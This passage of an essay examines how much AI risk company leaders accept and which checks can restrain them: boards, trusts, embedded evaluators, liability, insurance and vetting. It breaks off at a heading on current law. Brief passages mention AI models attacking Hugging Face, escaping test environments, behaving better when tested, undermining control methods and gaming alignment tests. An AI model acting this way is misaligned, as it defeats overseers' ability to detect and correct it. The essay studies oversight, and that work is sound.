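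The results also depend heavily on how much people care about the distant future. If they discount it much less, the threshold for unlimited consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% for a coefficient of two, but rises from 30% to 91% if AI also halves the death rate. This variation is a reason to treat the calculation as an aid to thinking rather than an estimate of what anyone should accept. The calculation also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and counting it as worse would lower the thresholds.

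The choice between now and never is unrealistic too. Suppose the risk is 20% today, but ten years of safety research would reduce it to 5%. For the person with the 29% threshold, going ahead immediately is worth 366 (80% of 458), while waiting ten years is worth about 413 by the same formula. This person should therefore wait, even though today's risk is below the threshold. That matches what Americans told CBS, and a leader with a high threshold could likewise have good reason to slow down.

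The preferences behind these gambles also justify spending a great deal on safety. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the usual value of a life to estimate that people would pay about $100,000 each to avoid a 1% chance of death. If the danger fell within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5% of national income every year to reduce it.

### Men, money and optimism

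All ten of the leaders listed earlier are men, and several are billionaires. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) drew on a survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Optimism about AI in general was concentrated among men and richer people, while women and people on lower incomes were substantially more concerned about harm. In the Fox News poll, women were also more likely than men to prefer careful development.

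A 1994 American study that Slovic co-wrote found similar differences with older hazards. White men saw less risk than everyone else in a range of environmental dangers. Much of the difference came from about 30% of the white men, who rated the risks extremely low. This group tended to be richer and better educated than other people and to trust the authorities more. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that AI may likewise look better to people for whom existing institutions already work well.

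A group of rich men would therefore probably be more optimistic about AI than the public even if nobody had selected them for boldness. But these surveys measure hope and worry, not how much risk people would accept once they agreed on the danger. Their results are also averages over thousands of people, so they are a poor guide to the views of ten very unusual men.

Working in technology does not by itself seem to make people complacent. In another YouGov survey, 43% of people who had ever worked in the industry were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all adults.

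### The leaders beside the public

Some of the leaders see about as much danger as the public does. Amodei's estimate of 25% and the 10% to 20% attributed to Musk are close to the public's average of 26% and median of 15%, which Rethink Priorities found in 2023. The comparison is rough because Amodei's figure may cover more than extinction. Altman's "very low" estimate and Zuckerberg's dismissals suggest that they may see less danger than most of the public.

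There is also some agreement about speed, since four of the leaders and most Americans favor a slower pace.

Even university researchers expect greater benefits from AI than the public does, so we can infer that the leaders, who have bet their careers on AI, do too. They probably also feel more in control of the danger than someone who reads about it in the news. Both would make them more willing to go ahead.

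No one knows whether leaders of frontier AI companies would accept more risk than the public for the same benefits, because the two groups have never answered the same question. Both could be asked for their "Faust parameter", the name the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2023 for the highest probability of extinction at which a person would let AI development continue. Aaronson gave his own as 2%. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) declines to give a number for his, saying only that it is far below the present risk, which he puts above 10%.

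A survey comparing leaders with the public would have to ask everyone to assume the same benefits, period and alternatives. A person might accept a 5% risk if the alternative were never to have advanced AI, 1% if it were a ten-year delay, and 20% if a rival would otherwise build it with less care. Respondents would also need to know whether the figure covers all models or a single new one. Häggström points out that if each new model brings a 2% chance of extinction, the total risk passes 50% after 35 models.

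Leaders might not answer even a perfect questionnaire honestly. A chief executive who publicly accepted a 10% chance of killing everyone would invite lawsuits and new laws, so the safe choice is to give a low number or no number at all. Altman has come closest to answering, by calling a 10% risk unacceptable. An anonymous survey of senior staff would be more informative, though it wouldn't measure the leaders' own views.

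### Consent

Even if such a survey found no gap, Häggström would still object that the companies are risking people's lives without asking them. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers, while Altman, Häggström writes, has asked very few, or perhaps none, of the eight billion people whose lives his products might put at risk.

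In medicine, such cases require each patient's informed consent. Häggström concedes that this rule does not work for technologies that affect everyone. If every person had a veto, one refusal could stop any large project, and most technical progress would end. If a majority could decide, some people would face a danger they had refused, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that this is no longer informed consent.

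Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. He wrote in August 2025 that neither condition held. A year later the situation had improved only somewhat. AI had become more prominent in politics, but 39% of the adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither American party to handle it well, so many people who wanted a slower pace had no obvious way to vote for one. According to Public First, 44% of Americans did not know that leading AI companies were trying to build superintelligence, and only 23% thought building it was a good idea. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against the dangers of AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults and described their knowledge of the technology as "broad, but not deep".

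A defender of the companies could answer that refusing to build AI also harms people without their consent. If AI would soon cure cancer, some patients would die during a delay they never agreed to. This is a serious objection because, in Jones's calculation, longer lives do more than wealth to justify a gamble. But people who survive a delay can still change their minds and end it, while extinction is irreversible. The patients' claim also gives them a reason to want a vote, but it doesn't give a chief executive the right to decide for them or for everyone else.

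## Checks inside the company

Voters have not yet had the informed say over AI that Häggström wants. For now, resistance to a leader who takes too much risk will mostly come from people in or near the company, such as directors, risk officers, outside evaluators and staff. They can correct the leader's *p*, overrule a leader whose acceptance threshold is too high, or change what the leader stands to gain. A check that does one of these well may not do the others at all.

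### What has restrained chief executives elsewhere

In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It led listed American companies to fill most of their board seats, and every seat on the committee that oversees the accounts, with independent directors, who don't work for the company or depend on it. *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence* (Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda, 2014) examines how this affected overconfident chief executives, identified mainly by how long they held on to stock options. It uses about 22,000 observations from 1992 to 2012, each covering one company in one year.

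Before the act, overconfident chief executives invested more aggressively than their peers. Afterward they cut investment closer to their industries' norms, and their companies became less risky. The companies also paid higher dividends, made better acquisitions, performed better and rose in value.

Internet shares had collapsed shortly before the act, which could also have made chief executives more cautious. Banerjee and colleagues therefore looked separately at companies that had met the act's requirements before it passed. The crash affected these companies too, so if it had caused the changes among overconfident chief executives, the same changes should have appeared there. They were absent. The least confident quarter of chief executives did not change their behavior significantly either. This is fairly strong evidence that the act caused the changes, although companies that chose independent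 boards early may have differed in other ways.

Independent directors probably helped by correcting a mistaken *p*, because an overconfident chief executive had to defend plans to people who saw them differently. But directors can also vote down a gamble whose odds the chief executive has judged correctly. The study can't separate these effects, because its option test may pick up a taste for risk as well as overconfidence.

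Shareholders can also sue chief executives. *Overconfident CEOs are more likely to get sued* (Stevens Institute of Technology, 2018) describes research by Banerjee and others on 1,500 large companies and nearly 1,400 class actions from 1996 to 2012. Shareholders were 33% more likely to sue overconfident chief executives than other chief executives. If the usual chance of a suit in a given year were 3%, theirs would be 4%. After a suit, overconfident chief executives took less risk and were less likely to face another suit. Some also began to handle their own stock options more cautiously, and companies that then replaced their chief executive were less likely to appoint another overconfident one.

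Part of this improvement may not be real. Shareholders usually sue after the share price has fallen sharply, and a fall wipes out the valuable options that the test for overconfidence requires. A chief executive can therefore stop testing as overconfident without having learned anything. If chief executives do learn from being sued, the lawsuit corrects their *p* and also gives them more reason not to exaggerate. But a lawsuit comes after the loss, which is too late if a catastrophe leaves no one to bring it.

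Research on banks comes closer to the problem of rare disasters. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) scored more than 70 large American banking groups on the strength of their risk management. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, ranked among its five best-paid people and earned a lot relative to the chief executive. It also scored higher if its board had an active and experienced risk committee. Between 1995 and 2010, a high score went with lower tail risk the following year, measured by how far a bank's shares fell on the worst 5% of trading days. Banks with high scores before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns during it.

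A cautious bank may both hire a powerful risk officer and lend carefully, so the officer may not be the cause. The result is still plausible, because a risk officer with enough standing can correct a chief executive's estimate and, if that fails, take the matter to the board.

Few AI developers have described anything similar. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the published safety policies of twelve companies, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%. Anthropic got 75%, and three others got 25% for mentioning a related role. Seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit, and most policies did not make clear who would make the final decision on steps such as pausing development. The scores cover only published policies, so some companies may have better checks than they have described.

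All of this evidence concerns checks that protect investors. Directors had good reason to restrain overconfident chief executives after 2002 because restraint made their companies more valuable, but in an AI race it could make a company less valuable. A director who looks after only shareholders should stop a chief executive from wasting money on data centers, but should also object if the chief executive gives up the company's lead to protect the public. At Good Technology, directors with the wrong financial interests pushed for more risk.

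OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to avoid this problem by becoming public benefit corporations, a legal form in which directors must consider more than shareholders' profits. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. This lets directors consider harm to people outside the company, but they decide how much weight to give it. They could conclude, as Amodei has, that the world is safer if Anthropic stays near the front of AI development.

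### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's directors were unusually free to act against their chief executive. They ran a nonprofit that controlled the company, and their duty was to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors. On November 17, 2023, they dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them.

Gioino (2026) describes the aftermath of Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. The board gave in, and Altman returned five days after he was dismissed. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats, and several prominent safety researchers later left the company.

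Gioino writes that the directors reportedly acted partly out of concern for safety. OpenAI gave a different account in March 2024, when it said a review by the law firm WilmerHale had traced the dismissal to a loss of trust and not to concerns about product safety. Murati's later testimony also concerned candor. The episode is therefore a poor test of whether a board will stop a leader from taking a catastrophic risk, though it is a better test of whether a board can remove a popular founder.

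The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't run the company without its staff. Even an employee who didn't much care who was chief executive had a reason to sign the threat to leave, because shares in an AI company are worth little once most of its researchers have gone. The more people signed, the stronger that reason became. Investors had no vote on the board, but Microsoft could make the threat credible by offering jobs.

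Microsoft's offer also weakened the case for holding firm. If the staff had moved, they would probably have kept building the same kind of AI under Altman, at a company whose directors answered to ordinary shareholders. The danger after OpenAI stopped, *q* in the earlier rule, would hardly have fallen. A board willing to sacrifice the company for safety might have lost it without making AI any safer.

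Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, whose paper Gioino summarizes, argue more broadly that directors who can override investors for the sake of a mission may harm both the mission and the investors. Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed that independent directors could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the license of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent.

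Fried thinks OpenAI's directors also achieved the opposite of what they wanted. He may be right, but the lesson rests on two failures. By his and Reiter's count, only three companies have ever had such guardians, and the third is Anthropic. OpenAI's directors also helped their opponents by telling the staff very little about their reasons and having no successor ready whom the staff would accept. Directors with written evidence and a respected candidate might have kept more of the staff.

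### Who can overrule the leaders today

| Company | Who can remove its AI leader | Who controls those people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The company's board | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints every director |
| Anthropic | The company's board | A trust, which elects most of the directors, and the seven founders, who can elect the rest |
| Google DeepMind | The management of Google's parent company, Alphabet | Alphabet's board; Google's two founders hold about half of the shareholder votes |
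| Meta | Zuckerberg can remove Wang; only the board can remove Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, who holds most of the votes |
| SpaceX | Musk can remove the head of the AI division; only the board can remove Musk | Musk, who holds most of the votes |

At Meta and SpaceX, the chief executive can replace the directors. Their advice may correct a mistaken *p*, but they can't do much about a founder whose threshold is too high. The heads of the AI units are easier to remove, but only by the founders or people who answer to the founders.

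At Google DeepMind, Hassabis reports to Pichai, who can overrule him. Alphabet, with its many profitable businesses, also has more to lose from a disaster than a startup does. But Alphabet could increase the risk by overruling Hassabis if he wanted to slow down and it wanted a product.

OpenAI reorganized in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the whole board, and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can veto decisions that concern safety. On paper this is the strongest check at any of these companies, because the committee can block a model's release without dismissing anyone. A founder's supporters might accept a delayed release more readily than a dismissal.

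But nearly every director of the foundation also sits on the company's board, as Gioino notes, so mostly the same people would be on both sides of any disagreement between the two bodies. According to Fried, Altman selected the current board. Christiano's arrival in September 2026 partly answers that complaint. He can bring the safety committee a well-informed, pessimistic estimate of *p*, but he has only one vote. The committee also can't veto a decision it doesn't hear about, and Murati's account of the skipped safety review gives some reason to doubt that it would always be told.

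### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic's arrangement changed when the company went public in November 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. In principle, these directors could dismiss Amodei.

The trust has not always used this power fully. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in early October, before the listing. The trust could elect four of the seven directors but had left one of its seats empty since May. The remaining six directors were three elected by the trust, one elected by the investors, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela. The chief executive could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest. He presumably could not have broken a tie over his own dismissal, but a tied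 vote would still have left him in the job.

Ordinary shareholders have little say at Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the seven founders jointly own a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything shareholders decide, including who fills the board seats that the trust doesn't. If most of the founders can't agree, that share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Amazon and Google own shares without votes.

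The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stake. If they do, they will have less money tied to the company's success, which weakens one incentive to take risks. Their voting power will not shrink, because the special share has no financial value and its votes don't depend on how many other shares they own.

Before the listing, Fried preferred Anthropic's design to OpenAI's because a large majority of investors could abolish the trust. He argued that trustees who know this will push the company only as far as investors can tolerate. That makes a fiasco like the one at Ben & Jerry's less likely. It also makes the trust weakest in the case where it matters most, a long and expensive halt, because investors are least likely to tolerate one.

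The founders now matter more than the investors. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. Anthropic's formal rules therefore now resemble what happened informally at OpenAI in 2023, when the staff and a founder defeated the board. If the founders and staff are more worried than investors, as Hubinger and Marks appear to be, this may protect a cautious policy from shareholders who want faster growth. It offers much less protection if the founders themselves misjudge the danger.

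Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its four trustees in October were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and a Harvard physicist who advises the government. Bernanke knows a great deal about how institutions fail in a crisis. But the trustees would have to rely on Anthropic's staff, or on outsiders with access to the models, to judge whether a model might escape human control.

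Investors are unlikely to insist on more control. Lichtenberg quotes figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in America in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class have done slightly worse than comparable stocks. Shareholders who do well under a powerful founder have little reason to object, even if the founder's decisions are bad for everyone else.

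### Evaluators at the next desk

Outside evaluators used to test models mainly just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. The attack on Hugging Face came from a model still in development, and a dangerous model could do harm inside a company long before customers see it. A model may also behave better when it can tell it is being tested. And much of the risk depends on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every copy of a model, and evaluators can't learn about those by testing the model alone.

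On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun work with access like that of employees. Anthropic gave the six of them equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasized, but it can demand that they remove some sensitive details.

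Removing the veto matters even if a company would seldom use it. Suppose evaluators find a serious problem in 30 of 100 reviews, and companies block 20 of those 30 reports. Readers would see 80 reports, 10 of which describe a serious problem, so the rate would appear to be 12.5% instead of 30%. Readers would also have to distrust the favorable reports, because they couldn't know what was missing.

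Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that METR's earlier terms allowed Anthropic to block their review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but readers have only METR's word for this.

METR's access to private data soon led to a public disagreement. On November 5, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Five days later, in an amended share filing, Anthropic said it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress, although it based this on models it expected to build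 and not on what it had observed. The timing doesn't prove that METR's review prompted this statement, but evaluators could bring about this kind of correction to *p*.

Outsiders have a harder time checking METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to publish its main conclusions, disclose the cuts, and say which findings depended on the removed evidence, but readers have to trust METR's account of that evidence.

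Outsiders can trust a bank's audit without seeing every account because the auditor applies standards that other auditors know. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report how their models do on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. Until there are standards, an evaluator's conclusion is largely a judgment, and other experts can't examine it without seeing the evidence.

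Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) thinks the comparison is badly misleading, because METR has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify it. Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic and METR announced the terms, and the dispute over the early warning threshold suggests that METR is willing to contradict its host. But the point about authority still holds, because a bank supervisor can back any request with legal powers, whereas METR can only publish what it finds.

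OpenAI followed a month later with a more limited program. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

Two of the four have described their work in some detail. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). They will look for signs that models try to undermine the methods for controlling them or their successors. They will check whether training rewards such behavior, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect it in the models' reasoning. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo explain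 publicly what it was and wasn't able to do. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. Such a review could be as valuable as another test, because OpenAI's leaders get much of their information about the danger from these tests.

Altman had pledged on September 12 to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's program but concludes that it does not keep that promise. Many safety researchers agree, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Amodei's theory is that a careful company can lead its rivals to copy good practices. OpenAI did copy this one within about two months, but in a weaker form.

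Evaluators can correct mistaken estimates of *p*, the probability of catastrophe, including those held by directors, customers and governments. They do little about a high tolerance for risk. A leader who would accept a 10% chance of catastrophe can still proceed after evaluators estimate it at 8%. Evaluators' effect on incentives depends on whether a bad report harms the company, for example by driving away customers or recruits.

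### Choosing and paying the next leader

A board could also choose leaders by asking candidates for forecasts and checking how accurate those forecasts were, instead of promoting whoever has the best results. Directors who promote on results may end up with a gambler or an optimist, as the earlier example of 100 managers showed.

Suppose a board asks two candidates to estimate the chance of each of 50 independent events over the next year, such as a model getting around a particular safeguard, and each event has a 20% chance of happening. One candidate says 20% every time and the other says 5%. The board scores each forecast by the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The accurate candidate's average error will be about 0.16 and the optimist's about 0.18. Over 50 events, the accurate candidate has about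 a 90% chance of getting the better score.

This would screen out some people who underestimate ordinary failures. It would be a weaker test of how they judge extinction risk, because there is no record of past outcomes to compare with their judgment. It also wouldn't detect a person who forecasts well and doesn't mind the danger. To find that out, directors would have to ask candidates what level of risk, or what evidence, would make them stop, and put the answer in writing. A candidate might give a cautious answer just to get the job, but the board could still hold them to it.

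Better selection criteria can help only when there is a vacancy, and a founder who controls the votes decides when there is one. The criteria could matter sooner at OpenAI, where the founder doesn't control the board, and eventually at Anthropic. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough of the founders have left, though by then the founders may have trained their likely successors.

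Changes to pay address the incentive directly. In the earlier example, an executive's stock options paid $10 million under a safe plan and an average of $20 million under a risky one that failed half the time. Suppose the executive also has *D* million dollars of deferred pay, which the company cancels if the risky plan fails. The average gain from the risky plan then falls to 20 − *D*/2 million dollars. For an executive who cares only about the average, the safe plan is better once *D* is above 20.

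Deterring executives with financial penalties becomes impractical when disasters are rare. If skipping safety tests earns an executive an extra $1 million and brings a 1% chance of disaster, the executive would have to stand to lose about $100 million to offset that incentive. In the worst case, nobody would be left to enforce the contract. A board would therefore have to tie pay to earlier warning signs, such as a model escaping from a test environment. That gives executives a reason to hide such incidents, so someone whose pay doesn't depend on the number of incidents would have to count them.

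Pay also has little influence on founders. According to Lichtenberg, each of Anthropic's founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the November offering price of $83. A safety bonus of several million dollars would be too small to matter to them, but it could matter a good deal to the managers below them, who decide from day to day whether a test is finished.

### Staff who can raise the alarm

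Directors, trustees and evaluators all depend on people who see problems as they happen. Suppose ten employees know that someone has skipped a safety test. If each has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 18%. If a safe way to report raises each person's chance to 10%, the chance of at least one report rises to 65%. This is the unilateralist's curse, in which an action becomes more likely when any one member of a group can take it alone. Here it works in the public's favor, because one worried person is enough. It will also produce false alarms, but investigating one is usually far less harmful than missing a real problem could be.

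Employees who report problems can suffer for it. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving when he did, and someone who stays may fear for a promotion. A company could let staff report anonymously to independent directors or talk privately to outside evaluators. OpenAI's rules for its evaluators provide for discussions with employees. Such channels correct a leader's mistaken *p*, and an executive is also less likely to cut corners if the board will probably hear about it.

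But staff don't always side with caution. They own shares and admire their leaders, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff used their power to bring back a dismissed chief executive. By July 2026, though, many employees in the industry had signed the appeal for ways to control the pace of AI research. How staff act in another dispute between a board and a founder may depend on whether the directors can show them evidence of danger.

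Employees who raise an alarm also need someone who can act on it. A worried employee at OpenAI could try to reach a safety committee with a veto, and one at Anthropic could try the directors the trust elected. At Meta and SpaceX, the final decision inside the company belongs to a founder whom nobody can outvote, so employees who fail to persuade him can only leave or turn to someone outside.

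## Laws, liability and limits that bind every company

A worried employee who can't persuade the chief executive can still go to a regulator, a court or a legislature. These outsiders know less about the company than its directors do, but they can bind every frontier AI company.

A cautious company can lose its lead to a bolder rival. Amodei notes in the November essay, which Parekh (2026) summarized in *AI*, that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six months of extra tests could therefore be enough to lose the lead. In *Three Points on AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), a blog post sponsored by the AI startup Mechanize, the economics writer Nicholas Decker argues that companies can take burdensome precautions only while they are ahead, and that if the leaders paused, those behind would catch up and take more risk.

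Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a company could pause training for a limited time, have its researchers work on safety and products in the meantime, and resume if nobody followed. Such a pause would set the company back less than Decker fears, but someone would have to judge whether rivals were really slowing down, and Irving notes that companies seldom act on such ambiguous evidence.

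The companies could also agree to slow down together, but antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter companies even from lawful cooperation on safety. A private agreement also wouldn't bind a company that refused to join, whereas a law can bind every company and remove the antitrust risk.

### Making developers pay for harm

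Liability makes whoever causes harm pay the victims. In the rule for going ahead, it moves strangers' losses into the company's own *L*.

Suppose a developer can gain $2 billion by skipping a month of safety tests, but skipping them adds 1% to the chance of a disaster. The damages it expects to pay depend on the size of the disaster and on how much the company is worth, because a bankrupt company can't pay in full.

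| Harm to outsiders | Expected harm from skipping the tests | Expected bill if the company is worth $100 billion | Expected bill if it is worth $1 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $500 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| $50 trillion | $500 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion |

In the second row, liability leads the large company to run the tests, but the small one still gains by skipping them. In the third row, the large company also runs the tests, but it would skip them for a gain of $11 billion, even though the expected harm is $500 billion.

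Companies seem to respond to liability. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies liable for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. The finance researchers Pat Akey and Ian Appel found that toxic emissions from the affected subsidiaries then rose by 5% to 9%.

The threat of a lawsuit gives a company no extra reason to avoid causing human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial remedy: courts would add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer was also risking a disaster too large for it to pay for. For example, if developers cause a hundred accidents costing $100 million each for every disaster costing $1 trillion, an extra $10 billion per accident would cover the disaster in advance. But that is a hundred times the actual loss, and the Supreme Court has indicated that punitive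 damages should rarely exceed nine times the loss.

How well liability deters risk-taking also depends on the chief executive's own estimate of the danger. A chief executive who thinks skipping the tests raises the chance of a $500 billion disaster by only 0.1 percentage points expects to pay an extra $0.5 billion on average, and skips them. Liability therefore corrects indifference to strangers much better than it corrects overconfidence.

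Courts have begun to hear such cases. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The same month, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five developers to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal. The nonprofits are suing before a disaster happens, so they avoid the problem of having nobody left to sue. But their suit relies partly on the leaders' own warnings, and if it succeeds, leaders will have a good reason not to share their estimates of the danger.

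Amodei wants developers who fail to take reasonable care to remain liable, even if they have complied with every AI regulation. He doesn't think liability alone is enough. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### Insurance that developers must buy

Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that compulsory insurance could correct some errors that liability does not, including the overconfidence of founders in a young industry with many venture-backed startups.

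An insurer sets its premium by its own estimate of the danger. In the example, an insurer who believes that skipping the tests adds one percentage point to the chance of a $500 billion disaster would charge about $5 billion more to cover an untested model. A chief executive who sees no danger would still have to weigh that premium against a gain of $2 billion. A chief executive who enjoys gambling would have to do the same, because the premium is due whether or not the disaster happens. If the law requires full cover, a small company faces the same premium as a large one.

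This assumes the insurer can tell whether the company ran the tests. If it can't, the premium is the same either way, and the company saves $2 billion by skipping them while the insurer bears the added risk. Economists call this moral hazard. In Trout's framework, insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness the cover encourages. Insurers can inspect the company, set safety conditions, make it pay part of any loss, and refuse a claim if it broke the rules. They can also fund safety research that no single developer would pay for, because its rivals would benefit too.

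Trout expects this to work best for catastrophes that hit people other than the company's customers. A customer who gets bad answers from a chatbot can switch to another, so the developer already loses business over that failure, but a bystander can't put that pressure on the developer.

Trout recommends a narrow insurance requirement that covers catastrophes and leaves out routine claims. A single specialized insurer would cover the few major developers, ideally as a mutual owned by the developers themselves. Each developer would then help pay for its rivals' accidents and have a reason to want those rivals inspected. Several competing insurers might instead cut prices to win business and overlook danger. Trout would also bar pure captives, insurers owned by the company they insure, because the premium could then reflect a founder's optimism.

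Some encouraging evidence comes from the oil and gas industry. Producers in Texas could once go bankrupt and leave the state to deal with their wells. The economist Judson Boomhower found that after Texas began requiring financial guarantees from producers, small producers did much less environmental damage and some production moved to larger companies. But insurers have decades of records on oil wells and none on AI systems that escape human control.

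Critics of this kind of regulation point to insurers who priced risks too low, or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information. Trout accepts that real cases support both sides. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks. The company did not fund the paper but could profit from the policy.

The other limit is the size of the loss. American nuclear operators must carry insurance and share the cost of a major accident, but only up to about $16 billion, after which Congress would have to decide who pays. The world's reinsurers, which insure insurers, together hold less than $1 trillion in capital. An insurer could therefore set a premium that reflects the risk of a $50 billion cyberattack but not of a $50 trillion disaster, and neither insurance nor liability would be of any use after human extinction.

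### Vetting the people in charge

Liability and insurance change what a decision costs, whoever makes it. A suitability test is meant to change who decides.

Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, in force since 2016, a bank's senior managers need regulators' approval before they start. Regulators consider their honesty, reputation, competence and personal finances. Each manager also has a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators can fine or ban a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their own area.

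The evidence that this regime changes conduct is weak. In a 2020 review by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, about 95% of the firms surveyed thought it had improved behavior. But they were answering their own regulator, and the review did not compare them with similar banks outside the regime. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £640,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower, but they did not remove him, and he stayed until 2021.

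An earlier failure shows how hard it is to judge suitability in advance. In 2010, under the previous rules, regulators accepted Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with little banking experience, as chair of the Co-operative Bank. Three years later the bank was £1.5 billion short of capital. Members of Parliament heard that he got the job partly because he did well on psychometric tests.

A test of AI leaders' appetite for risk would probably do no better, because existing measures agree only weakly with one another. Suppose 10 of 100 candidates are reckless, and a test fails 70% of the reckless ones and 20% of the others. It would fail 7 reckless candidates and 18 others, and it would pass 3 reckless ones.

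Regulators could more usefully check documented facts, such as whether a candidate has misled colleagues or directors about safety and whether the candidate's past forecasts came true. The written statement of responsibilities may matter more than the test, because it could name the person who decides whether to pause.

Such a test would also be easy to abuse. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman". A government that could approve chief executives might use this power against a critic, or against anyone who wanted to slow down. The test could also favor people who underestimate the danger or hide their views, because a leader who admits to seeing a 25% chance of disaster might fail while one who calls the risk "very low" passes. A regulator with published criteria, whose decisions candidates could challenge in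 court, would reduce the risk of abuse but not remove it.

Even an honest test can leave a founder in control, because a founder who fails it could appoint a loyal deputy and keep their voting power. British regulators deal with this by vetting anyone who wants to acquire 10% or more of a bank.

### What the law requires so far

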